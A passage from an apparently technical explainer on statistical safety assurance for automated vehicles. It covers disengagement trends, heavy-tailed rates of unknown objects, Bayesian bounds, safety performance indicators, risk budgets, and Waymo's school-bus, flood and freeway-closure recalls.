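Researchers disagree about whether Waymo's technology improved. Hong and colleagues' curve falls from about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05, and they conclude that it improved overall. Pan and colleagues found a slope of −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011 under the plain Poisson model, which looks like a weak decline. Allowing for clustering raises the standard error to 0.016, and they recommend continued monitoring rather than claiming progress. Their caution seems right. Hong and colleagues found almost no difference between individual vehicles, so the extra scatter probably came from something that affected the whole fleet, such as a software release or a change of routes.

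Pony AI's steep fall should also be interpreted with caution because its size depends heavily on two vehicles. They drove about ten miles a day and accounted for all the disengagements in the first 200 days, which is why the curve starts at 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles.

The Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto curves fit Waymo's data from two years of driving with 123 vehicles almost equally well, scoring 2769.70 and 2769.78 on a standard measure of fit in which lower is better. The data therefore don't show whether disengagements will eventually run out, as the Gompertz curve implies, or continue indefinitely, as the Musa–Okumoto curve implies.

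Zhao and colleagues dealt with this uncertainty by testing the forecasts. They applied several growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements from 51 months. Each model predicted the distance to the next disengagement from the previous ones. The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. They then used each model's past errors to recalibrate it, which brought the predictions closer together. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

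Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. For randomly spaced events, the median gap is 69 per cent of the average. Waymo's 2018 rate was one disengagement every 11,017 miles, so the median gap would be about 7,600 miles. The models are more useful for checking whether a forecast has been reliable than for producing a better number. Even a model with a good record can fail after a software update, because it has no data on the new version until something goes wrong.

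All three studies use disengagements, most of which are unrelated to unknown objects. The studies show how the methods behave with real driving data, but none estimates how often a vehicle meets something outside its taxonomy.

### When a falling count misleads

Suppose the shuttles drive another 200,000 km and the count of unknown objects falls from 40 to 20. If the true rate were constant, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so something has probably changed. It need not be the street or the shuttle's ability to cope:

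| Possible cause | First 200,000 km | Second 200,000 km | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attentive review | Reviewers confirm 20% of 200 flags | Reviewers confirm 10% of 200 flags | Ask other people to review a sample from both periods |
| Easier routes | 40,000 km in the busy square | None in the square | Calculate a rate for each area |
| Changed detector | Flags 80% of unknown objects | Flags 40% of unknown objects | Repeat the test with seeded objects |

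Any of these would halve the count. A change of routes is the easiest to overlook because the rate in each area can stay the same. Suppose the shuttles meet 60 unknown objects per 100,000 km in the square and 10 elsewhere. In the first period they meet 24 in the square and 16 elsewhere, for a total of 40. In the second period, roadworks close the square and the total falls to 20. The developer can avoid this error by comparing rates for the same area, or by weighting each area's rate by the driving planned there for the service.

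Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, list "easy" miles and software changes during a test campaign among the threats to the validity of road testing. A software change can make the results misleading even if it doesn't change the monitor, because a shuttle that now keeps further from the kerb may no longer detect objects there.

If test drivers supply the events, changes in their attention also matter. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) attributes both unnecessary and missed takeovers to imperfect supervision. Zhao and colleagues add that supervisors probably pay less attention as the driving system gets better, because they come to trust it. Takeovers may therefore become rarer as software improves partly because drivers are less alert.

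A rising count is also ambiguous. According to Koopman, the system may have become worse at dealing with unknowns, or the operational domain may have changed so that the ODD description needs an update. For unknown objects, the recorded names can usually help identify the cause. Fifteen extra sightings of the same new cargo bike would suggest that the street has changed, while fifteen unrelated objects after a software release would suggest that the detector has become more sensitive.

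### Heavy tails

Even an accurate arrival rate doesn't show how much a developer can gain by fixing what the vehicles find. In one imaginary town, there are ten types of unknown object, and a vehicle meets each type once per million km. In another, there are 1,000 types, and a vehicle meets each type once per 100 million km. Both towns have an arrival rate of one unknown object per 100,000 km, so a vehicle would meet about ten in a million km of testing in either town.

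Now suppose that engineers fix the vehicle's response to every type it has met, and that every fix works perfectly. A type with rate *λᵢ* has a probability of e^(−*λᵢT*) of staying unseen over a test distance *T*, so the expected remaining rate is

*R*(*T*) = Σ *λᵢ* e^(−*λᵢT*)

With ten types, the rate falls by about 63 per cent. With 1,000 types, it falls by about 1 per cent. Longer testing widens the difference before the second town starts to catch up:

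| Test distance | Remaining rate per 100,000 km, ten types | Remaining rate per 100,000 km, 1,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million km | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 10 million km | Almost 0 | 0.90 |
| 100 million km | Almost 0 | 0.37 |

The distribution in the 1,000-type town has a heavy tail, which means that rare types together make up a large share of events. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) gives a larger example, in which a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and the developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each will appear about ten times, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testing will reveal only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those will extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. His position paper, summarised in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for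 AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make such a car acceptably safe.

The developer doesn't know in advance which kind of town the vehicle is in, but repeated sightings help to tell. In a million km, the expected number of types seen exactly once is 3.7 in the ten-type town and 9.9 in the 1,000-type town, out of ten events in each. This expected number divided by the test distance equals *R*(*T*). The Good–Turing figure of 9 new types per 100,000 km is therefore also an estimate of the rate that would remain if the shuttle's developer fixed all 24 known types perfectly. The total rate would fall from 20 to 9 per 100,000 km, and more than half of that improvement would come from delivery robots.

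It is optimistic to assume that every fix works. If only half of them worked, the rate in the ten-type town would fall by 32 per cent instead of 63. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 news report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, but the attempt didn't work. Koopman speculates that it is hard to find the data that would correct a bad behaviour in systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving commands.

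Koopman doubts that developers will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future, partly because the world keeps changing. He also expects the problem to become more visible as fleets grow. If a shuttle meets an unknown object once per 100,000 km on average, ten shuttles that each drive 100 km a day would meet one about every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 would meet about one a day.

Some surprises in the tail involve no unknown object. Koopman's example is a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if a construction worker is holding it up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign are all in any reasonable taxonomy, so a count of unknown objects would miss this surprise, and the developer needs a separate count for unfamiliar combinations.

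### How far test mileage can go

Koopman and Wagner describe a hypothetical test programme with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 billion miles of simulation based on those recordings. Even a programme this large would miss many rare events. If a type of event happens once per 100 million miles, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never appears in the recordings and a 90 per cent chance that it never appears in the road tests. The simulation replays and varies what the cars recorded, so it cannot reliably produce the types of event they missed.

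Such events matter because there may be many types. With 100 types, a car would meet one every million miles. If engineers fixed every type in the recordings, about 37 types would remain, and a car would meet one of those every 2.7 million miles. If one in 20 of these encounters killed someone, there would be a death every 54 million miles. A developer who had claimed an average of at least 100 million miles between fatal crashes would be wrong, even if the road tests had passed without incident.

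Measuring deaths directly is no easier. Zhao and colleagues compare their results with a RAND Corporation study that used the human fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-event bound, automated vehicles would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate.

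The obstacle is the rarity of the event, so it affects some safety claims more than others. JHP found that field trials can be used to compare crash rates, at least in city traffic, because human drivers crash often enough to keep the required distance manageable. Unknown objects are also common enough to count, but they cause serious harm too rarely for a developer to easily estimate how often it happens.

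Engineers can get around this by estimating separately how often objects arrive and how often the vehicle mishandles them. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) treats the arrival rate as a property of the environment, which engineers can study without the finished vehicle. In its example, the road has fewer than one stationary object per 100 km and the car misses or detects too late fewer than one in 1,000 of them, so it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. The chances of error in the two estimates add up, so two limits at 97.5 per cent confidence give a combined limit at 95 per cent.

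For the shuttle, the upper limit on the arrival rate at 97.5 per cent confidence is 27 unknown objects per 100,000 km. If the shuttle handled 367 unusual objects on a track without a mistake, the developer could claim at the same confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1 per cent. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.27 mishandled objects per 100,000 km. Showing this by driving alone would take about 1.1 million km without a mishandled object, compared with 200,000 km of driving and a few weeks on a track. But the calculation holds only if the track objects are as difficult as those on the street, and nearly half of the unknown objects that the shuttle will meet there will be of types that nobody has seen.

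### Constant rates, independence and scenario tests

Nearly all these calculations assume that events are independent and occur at constant rates. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing environments can break both assumptions. They accept that the simple models can still be useful approximations. They are more critical of growth models, saying that nobody can trust these in advance and that even a model that usually predicts a system well can occasionally be seriously wrong about it.

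Assuming that unknown objects arrive at a constant rate is especially awkward because the developer is collecting the data to find out whether the street is changing. A practical compromise is to assume a constant rate only within a short period, for one area and one software version, and then compare periods. Each estimate then uses fewer events, so the intervals are wider.

The main target of the 2025 paper is scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose situations that are likely to be difficult. Full coverage of a list of scenarios doesn't reveal the remaining risk, so the paper proposes measuring the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario:

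*θ* = Σ *θᵢ* *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of real driving that belongs to category *i* and *θᵢ* is the failure probability within it. As in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, the result depends on the mix as well as on performance in each category.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer either. The researchers cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding 50 such faults could improve safety less than finding a single fault that causes frequent failures.

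They use a simple model to compare scenario tests with ordinary driving. Suppose the vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure in 0.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios, and engineers will fix it if they see it. After 1,000 random scenarios, it has a 37 per cent chance of remaining undetected. Now suppose the engineers instead divide the 1,000 tests equally between 20 categories, and the fault affects only one of them:

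| Share of driving in the affected category | Failures within that category | Chance that the fault survives 50 tests there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 90% |

Scenario tests are much better than random driving at finding a fault in a rare category and much worse at finding one in a common category. If the fault involves an object that belongs to no category, such as a delivery robot that nobody anticipated, the 20 sets of tests have no chance of finding it. Random driving still has a 63 per cent chance, provided that the robots are already on the street.

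### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about the failure rate, which has to be expressed as a full probability distribution, and updates it with test results. It can combine road tests with other evidence, such as analysis of an emergency braking system. With few or no failures in the data, an arbitrary choice of starting distribution can largely determine the answer.

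Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed in 2019, the assessor states only a probability *θ* that the vehicle already meets an engineering goal *ε*, along with a lower limit on how good it could possibly be. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below *p* is approximately

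*θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*))

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human fatality rate and *ε* a hundred times lower. An assessor who was initially 90 per cent sure that the vehicle met the goal would need 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who was initially only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million miles.

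The same ratios apply to unknown objects. To support a limit of 1.5 per 100,000 km, the shuttle's developer would need 200,000 km without an event by the ordinary bound. If the developer started with a 90 per cent belief that the rate was at least a hundred times lower than the limit, about 50,000 km without an event would be enough. With a 10 per cent belief, it would take about 346,000 km.

If one death has occurred, an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires 1.15 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, assuming all failure rates are equally likely at the start. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, even with the 90 per cent starting belief. It also never supports a claim stricter than *ε*, however far the vehicle drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than that.

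The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for *θ*. For a braking system, that evidence might come from a formal analysis or long use in other vehicles. It is hard to justify being 90 per cent sure that unknown objects will almost never appear in a new town. Experience in a similar town might help, but a developer whose shuttles met 40 unknown objects there would have little reason to believe this.

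## Using coverage and arrival rates in release and operating decisions

A developer whose shuttles meet 20 unknown objects per 100,000 km still has to decide whether the shuttles should carry passengers. The rate can inform that decision only if the developer has already set a maximum acceptable rate and decided what to do if the shuttles exceed it.

### Turning a measure into a safety performance indicator

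UL 4600 defines SPIs broadly, as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* narrows this by requiring a threshold and a claim in the safety case. A metric without both is only a key performance indicator. Smooth cornering, for example, matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even a 1 per cent rate of missed detections on one camera is not an SPI until someone works out how many misses the vehicle can tolerate, given its other sensors.

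The narrower definition suits coverage and arrival rates, because a developer can publish either for years without deciding what result would be bad. For the shuttle, the SPIs might be:

| Measure | Metric | Threshold | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD coverage | Scenarios per pair of tag and category, with the current software | At least 10, of which 3 on a road or track | Tests have exercised every pair in the ODD |
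| Hazard identification coverage | Share of hazards revealed by the past year's disengagements that were already in the log | At least 80% | The log contains most hazards that occur on the route |
| Unknown-object arrivals | Confirmed encounters per 100,000 km | At most 30 | Unknown objects cause no more than 3 serious injuries per 100 million km |

The matrix in the rain-and-night example would fail the first SPI despite its 100 per cent pooled coverage, because all ten pedestrian crossings at night were simulated. This SPI is mainly a condition for release. It fails again whenever a new software version makes old results unusable or a larger ODD adds empty cells.

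The hazard log in the earlier example contained 9 of the 12 hazards, or 75 per cent, so it would fail the second SPI. With so few hazards, accepting one more disputed match would raise the figure to 83 per cent and reverse the result. The ratio also gives a missing hazard that could kill someone the same weight as one that could scratch a bumper. A breach is therefore a good reason to review the log but not to stop the service. The developer needs a separate rule that triggers an immediate review if any potentially fatal hazard is missing. The 80 per cent threshold is a judgement about how many surprises the team will accept, not a calculation of risk.

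### Deriving a threshold from a risk budget

The arrival-rate threshold can come from a risk budget, which is the amount of harm the developer allows from one cause. For unknown objects, the expected rate of harm is

*H* = *λ* × *u* × *h*

where *λ* is the arrival rate, *u* is the chance that the shuttle responds unsafely to an unknown object and *h* is the chance that an unsafe response seriously injures someone. If the budget is *B*, the highest acceptable arrival rate is

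*λ*max = *B* / (*u* × *h*)

Suppose the budget is 3 serious injuries per 100 million km. The track tests with 367 unusual objects support a value of 1 per cent for *u*, and engineers estimate from crash records of slow vehicles that *h* is also 1 per cent. The threshold is then 3 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.01), which is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per km, or 30 per 100,000 km. The shuttles' measured rate of 20 per 100,000 km and its upper confidence limit of 27 are both below this threshold.

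If *h* were 2 per cent, the threshold would fall to 15 and the shuttles would already have exceeded it. The value of *u* is just as important, and it probably differs between familiar and unfamiliar objects. Of the 20 encounters per 100,000 km, about 11 were with familiar types and 9 with new ones. If the shuttles responded unsafely in 0.5 per cent of encounters with familiar types and 4 per cent of those with new types, they would cause about 4 serious injuries per 100 million km. That is over budget, even though the arrival rate is well under the original threshold. The developer should therefore add an SPI for new types and another that counts unsafe responses directly.

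### Deciding when a count has crossed the threshold

Ten shuttles that each drive 100 km a day cover about 30,000 km a month. At the threshold rate they would meet 9 unknown objects in that distance, and at their usual rate they would meet 6. The developer could treat any month with 10 or more as a breach, or could wait for a quarter with 28 or more:

| Period | Limit | Chance of a false alarm at the usual rate | Chance of a breach if the rate doubles |
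|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 9 | 8% | 76% |
| Three months | 27 | 2% | 93% |

The monthly rule would raise about one false alarm a year. The quarterly rule would raise one about every 14 years, but the shuttles could drive in a changed street for up to three months before it triggered. It makes sense to start an investigation after a monthly breach and suspend the claim after a quarterly one. These false alarm rates were calculated as if encounters were independent, so an event that clusters them, such as a street festival, would cause more false alarms than the table shows.

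Rare, serious events need a different rule, because a single event may be within the budget. *A More Precise Definition* gives the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km, which operators can check only across the whole fleet. Over 10 million km, a fleet whose incident rate exactly matched that budget would have at least one incident about 10 per cent of the time, and two or more about 0.5 per cent of the time. Engineers should still investigate the first incident, because its cause may reveal a problem that the incident count doesn't show.

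### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and Waymo's criteria

UL 4600 requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for its application and environment. Anything related to safety belongs in that case, including the SPIs in chapter 16 of the standard. SPIs can be lagging metrics, which count harm such as collisions, or leading metrics, which count possible precursors such as pedestrians that one sensor misses. Koopman and Wagner cite section 16 on setting risk targets and say developers should consider the rate of losses in comparable conditions and any extra risk to vulnerable road users.

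ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, focuses more on the engineering that produces the evidence. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) say it covers design, verification and validation, along with risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after deployment. They recommend using it together with UL 4600. For the shuttle, ISO/TS 5083 would guide the tests that fill the coverage matrix, and UL 4600 would guide the argument about what a full matrix proves.

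Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company uses to approve a release. Several resemble the measures in the table of SPIs. Under the system safety criterion, Waymo tracks what percentage of its planned safety analyses are complete and judges their breadth and depth. The percentage does not account for hazards that nobody planned to analyse. The high-severity criterion comes closer to an arrival rate, because it considers how often new scenarios with a high potential for injury turn up, as well as how many of the foreseeable ones Waymo has covered. Under the field safety criterion, staff monitor vehicles in service for new sources of risk and can suspend part or all of the service.

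Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. The owner of each method proposes them, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews them and a safety board approves them. This makes it harder to move a target after a disappointing result. But Waymo doesn't publish the targets, so nobody outside the company can check how demanding they are.

Favarò and colleagues also treat a failed target less strictly than the narrow definition of an SPI requires. They write that one failing indicator rarely establishes unreasonable risk, so Waymo weighs all twelve criteria together, although a single event has blocked a deployment before. A developer can follow both approaches by recording which claim a breach has falsified and then deciding whether the rest of the evidence is enough to keep driving. Without that record, a committee could explain away each breach separately.

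Approval can also come with limits. Waymo can leave new conditions such as denser fog out of the ODD, release software to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage, or allow more of that mileage in cities it knows well. Favarò and colleagues point out that two cities can have different weather, and therefore different risk, within the same permitted range of rainfall.

### Responding to a breach

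Suppose the ten shuttles have 31 encounters with unknown objects in a quarter, four more than the limit. Reviewers find that 13 were with a street-sweeping robot that the council has introduced in the square. Twice, a shuttle classified the robot as a litter bin and so passed too close to it.

The quickest response is to restrict the ODD. The robot works between six and eight in the morning, so the operator can keep the shuttles out of the square during those hours, starting the next day and without new software. If the recordings show unsafe behaviour, such a restriction is worth imposing before the investigation is complete.

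The developer then adds "sweeping robot" to the object taxonomy and extends the hazard log. If the log had an entry only for people whom the shuttle classifies as fixed objects, the robot also counts as a missing hazard, and hazard identification coverage falls. Thirteen encounters probably won't provide enough training data, so engineers might borrow a robot and record it on a track from other angles and in poor light. A new tag for the robot adds empty cells to the coverage matrix, which makes the coverage SPI false until engineers have tested the retrained software.

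Just adding the class would bring the count back down to 18, so the SPI would become true again even if the shuttle still passed the robot too closely. The breach should therefore stay open and the morning restriction should stay in place until the retest succeeds.

Raising the threshold is sometimes justified too. If new track tests showed that *u* was 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same budget would allow 60 encounters per 100,000 km. The developer should raise the threshold only on evidence collected for that purpose, and should record the change in the safety case, because a threshold that is raised after every breach does not limit risk.

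### A changed world, a new city or a worse system

In the sweeping-robot example, the names of the objects identified the cause. Often they don't, and the developer has to compare places and software versions:

| Cause | Where and when the rate rises | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The world has changed | On familiar streets, with old and new software | See whether a few new types account for the rise |
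| The service has entered a new city | Only in the new area | Calculate separate rates for old and new areas |
| The system has become worse | Across all areas, soon after a release | Run both software versions on the same recordings |

A gradual rollout provides an especially good comparison because shuttles with the old and new software drive the same streets in the same weeks. If five shuttles with the old version flagged 9 confirmed unknown objects and five with the new version flagged 22 over the same distance, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The streets could not explain the difference, but a more sensitive detector in the new version could, so engineers also need to compare how the two versions behaved near the objects.

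Waymo issued a recall after a software update made its cars worse at stopping for school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. When some cars were stopping for a school bus, the software then classified them as being in the way, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Field monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses traced the problem to a bad interaction between the new predictions and an older feature for making way for buses.

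Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a year later the US road-safety agency NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A software change that explains a rise may not explain every event, so the developer has to keep measuring the rate after the fix.

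An incident in San Antonio shows how expanding to a new city can expose an existing weakness. Waymo began operating there in February 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood washed the car into a creek.

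Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the company narrowed the approved scope of operation that day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles across the fleet, so Waymo evidently didn't regard the weakness as peculiar to San Antonio. In May, it was still developing a final remedy. An SPI for undetected ODD violations would have missed this event, because the car detected the water but responded to it badly. The risk budget represents that response as *u*.

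### Waymo's freeway closures

A failure can recur after a developer restricts the ODD, changes the software and then lifts the restriction, as happened when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

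Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began updating the software on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed down when it detected that it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One day after three cars entered a closure on US Route 101, another car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The California DMV's freeway ban took effect on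 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions for the May incidents, according to *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. By the end of November, it had no final remedy.

The event counts make it hard to tell whether the June update helped. The first filing lists 13 events in 38 days, and Rivers reports 11 in 40 days, but neither gives the number of freeway miles the cars drove or closures they encountered. The fleet had grown and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring, so the rate per mile could have risen or fallen. Several cars also entered the same closures, so the developer should count closures as well as cars. The most informative metric would be the share of closures on a car's path that the car failed to respect.

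Construction zones are a familiar condition, so a count of unknown objects would include none of these events. If the freeway service had relied only on an arrival-rate SPI, that SPI could have stayed true throughout. A crash count would not have given a warning either, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The company says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it is an average over all driving, so the cars could still have a serious weakness around road workers.

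### Positive Trust Balance

Koopman and Wagner explain that developers can confirm a low death rate only by putting many automated vehicles on the road, but need confidence in a low death rate to justify releasing them. A common criterion for release is positive risk balance, which requires the automated vehicle to be safer than comparable human driving. No practical amount of testing can establish this with high confidence, partly because of the heavy tail of rare events.

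Koopman and Wagner therefore propose Positive Trust Balance. A developer may release a vehicle that the evidence leads it to expect will be safe enough, even though the error bars still include unacceptable results. In return, it has to meet four conditions:

- It has done as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable.
- It has followed sound engineering practice, including the established standards for conventional software.
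- It uses SPIs and reports of near misses to find and correct problems in service.
- It has a strong safety culture, with enough openness to earn public trust.

The conditions do not allow a developer to lower its initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs, or to wait for several fatal crashes before acting. Koopman and Wagner also apply the conditions to small pilot services, which need their own decision that the vehicle is expected to be safe enough.

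However, other people bear the risk if the developer's expectation is wrong. A pedestrian injured in the first month does not benefit from an update in the second, and never agreed to take part in the trial. Koopman and Wagner acknowledge a "non-negligible potential" for more risk than desired, but argue that the overall risk may still be tolerable if feedback from service quickly reduces the uncertainty over the system's lifetime. That depends on how quickly problems are found and whether the fixes work. They also note that premature deployment could increase losses, even though a main reason for deploying quickly is to reduce the losses caused by human drivers.

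A mileage cap can limit the harm if the developer has underestimated the risk. Suppose the shuttle's true rate of serious injuries from unknown objects is 30 per 100 million km, ten times the budget. Ten shuttles would cause about 0.1 injuries a year and a thousand would cause about 11, so starting with ten is more responsible. But ten shuttles would probably injure nobody in the first year whether they met the budget or exceeded it tenfold, so the absence of injuries wouldn't justify expanding to a thousand. The developer would have to rely on leading metrics such as near misses and unsafe responses.

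Waymo's freeway events are a partial test of this approach. Waymo found the problem through monitoring and restricted its service before anyone was hurt. But the incidents continued after the first software fix, so committing to monitor and update is not enough. A developer also needs evidence that an update works before it lifts the restriction.

### Whether leading indicators predict harm

The transport consultancy TRL examined which SPIs a regulator could use in a proposed British monitoring scheme. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) calculated that automated vehicles would need to drive about 612 million miles without a death to show that they matched the fatality rate on Britain's urban roads. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 20 mph would take almost 35 years to cover that distance. A regulator can detect a dangerous vehicle from crash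 data much sooner. At the urban rate of 4.84 deaths per billion miles, two fatal crashes in the first 10 million miles would occur by chance only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Perren and colleagues therefore recommend using leading SPIs alongside crash data. Their candidates include ODD exits, driving close to the ODD's limits, correct detection of objects, disengagements and time to collision. All of these can produce far more data than crashes, but their correlation with harm is "yet to be established". The researchers chose them based on evidence from human drivers or a general understanding of what safe driving requires. They add that a threshold between safe and unsafe behaviour is difficult to define, and that an ODD exit doesn't always result from a system fault.

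This caution applies to the arrival-rate threshold because the formula *λ* × *u* × *h* links unknown objects to injuries only if *u* and *h* stay the same as the rate changes. If residents started leaving mattresses on the pavement, the arrival rate could double without much extra danger, because the shuttle avoids mattresses easily. But even a small rise could be very dangerous if it came from children riding a new type of electric toy.

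Developers can test the link by collecting leading and lagging data from the start and checking whether areas with more unknown objects also have more crashes. The shuttle's operator could not do this alone, because within its budget, ten shuttles would cause one serious injury from unknown objects about every 91 years. Minor contacts would accumulate faster, and Perren and colleagues suggest that less severe collisions can help predict the frequency of severe ones. Pooling data from several operators would also help if they all count events the same way.

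Until someone has established a link between arrival rates and safety, a rate above the threshold is a good reason to investigate and take an easy precaution, but a rate below it is much weaker evidence that the service is safe.

### Monitoring duties after approval

Regulators in the main markets require, or are preparing to require, some monitoring of vehicles in service, but much of it concerns crashes and other serious events. In the US, NHTSA's standing general order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report under Part 573 of the federal regulations, which is how the dates of Waymo's school-bus and freeway events became public. Neither rule requires a company to report a harmless encounter with an unknown object. California's reports cover a wider range of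 events, including system failures, immobilisations and hard braking, and the freeway ban shows that the state can restrict a service before anyone is injured.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences after approval. UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, will introduce in-service monitoring and reporting in the countries that apply it.

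In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish annual reports. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full regime in the second half of 2027. Under TRL's earlier proposal, manufacturers would calculate the safety performance indicators, and an in-use regulator would gather comparable data on human drivers and compare the two. The regulator would also develop the thresholds, and the approval authority would be accountable for them, whereas Waymo sets its own thresholds.

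Public thresholds would let outsiders see when a company had crossed one. The thresholds would have to vary, because Perren and colleagues expect safety targets to differ between ODDs and uses. A limit that suits a shuttle at 20 km/h in a town square could be far too lax for a robotaxi on a freeway, where an unsafe response is much more likely to kill someone.
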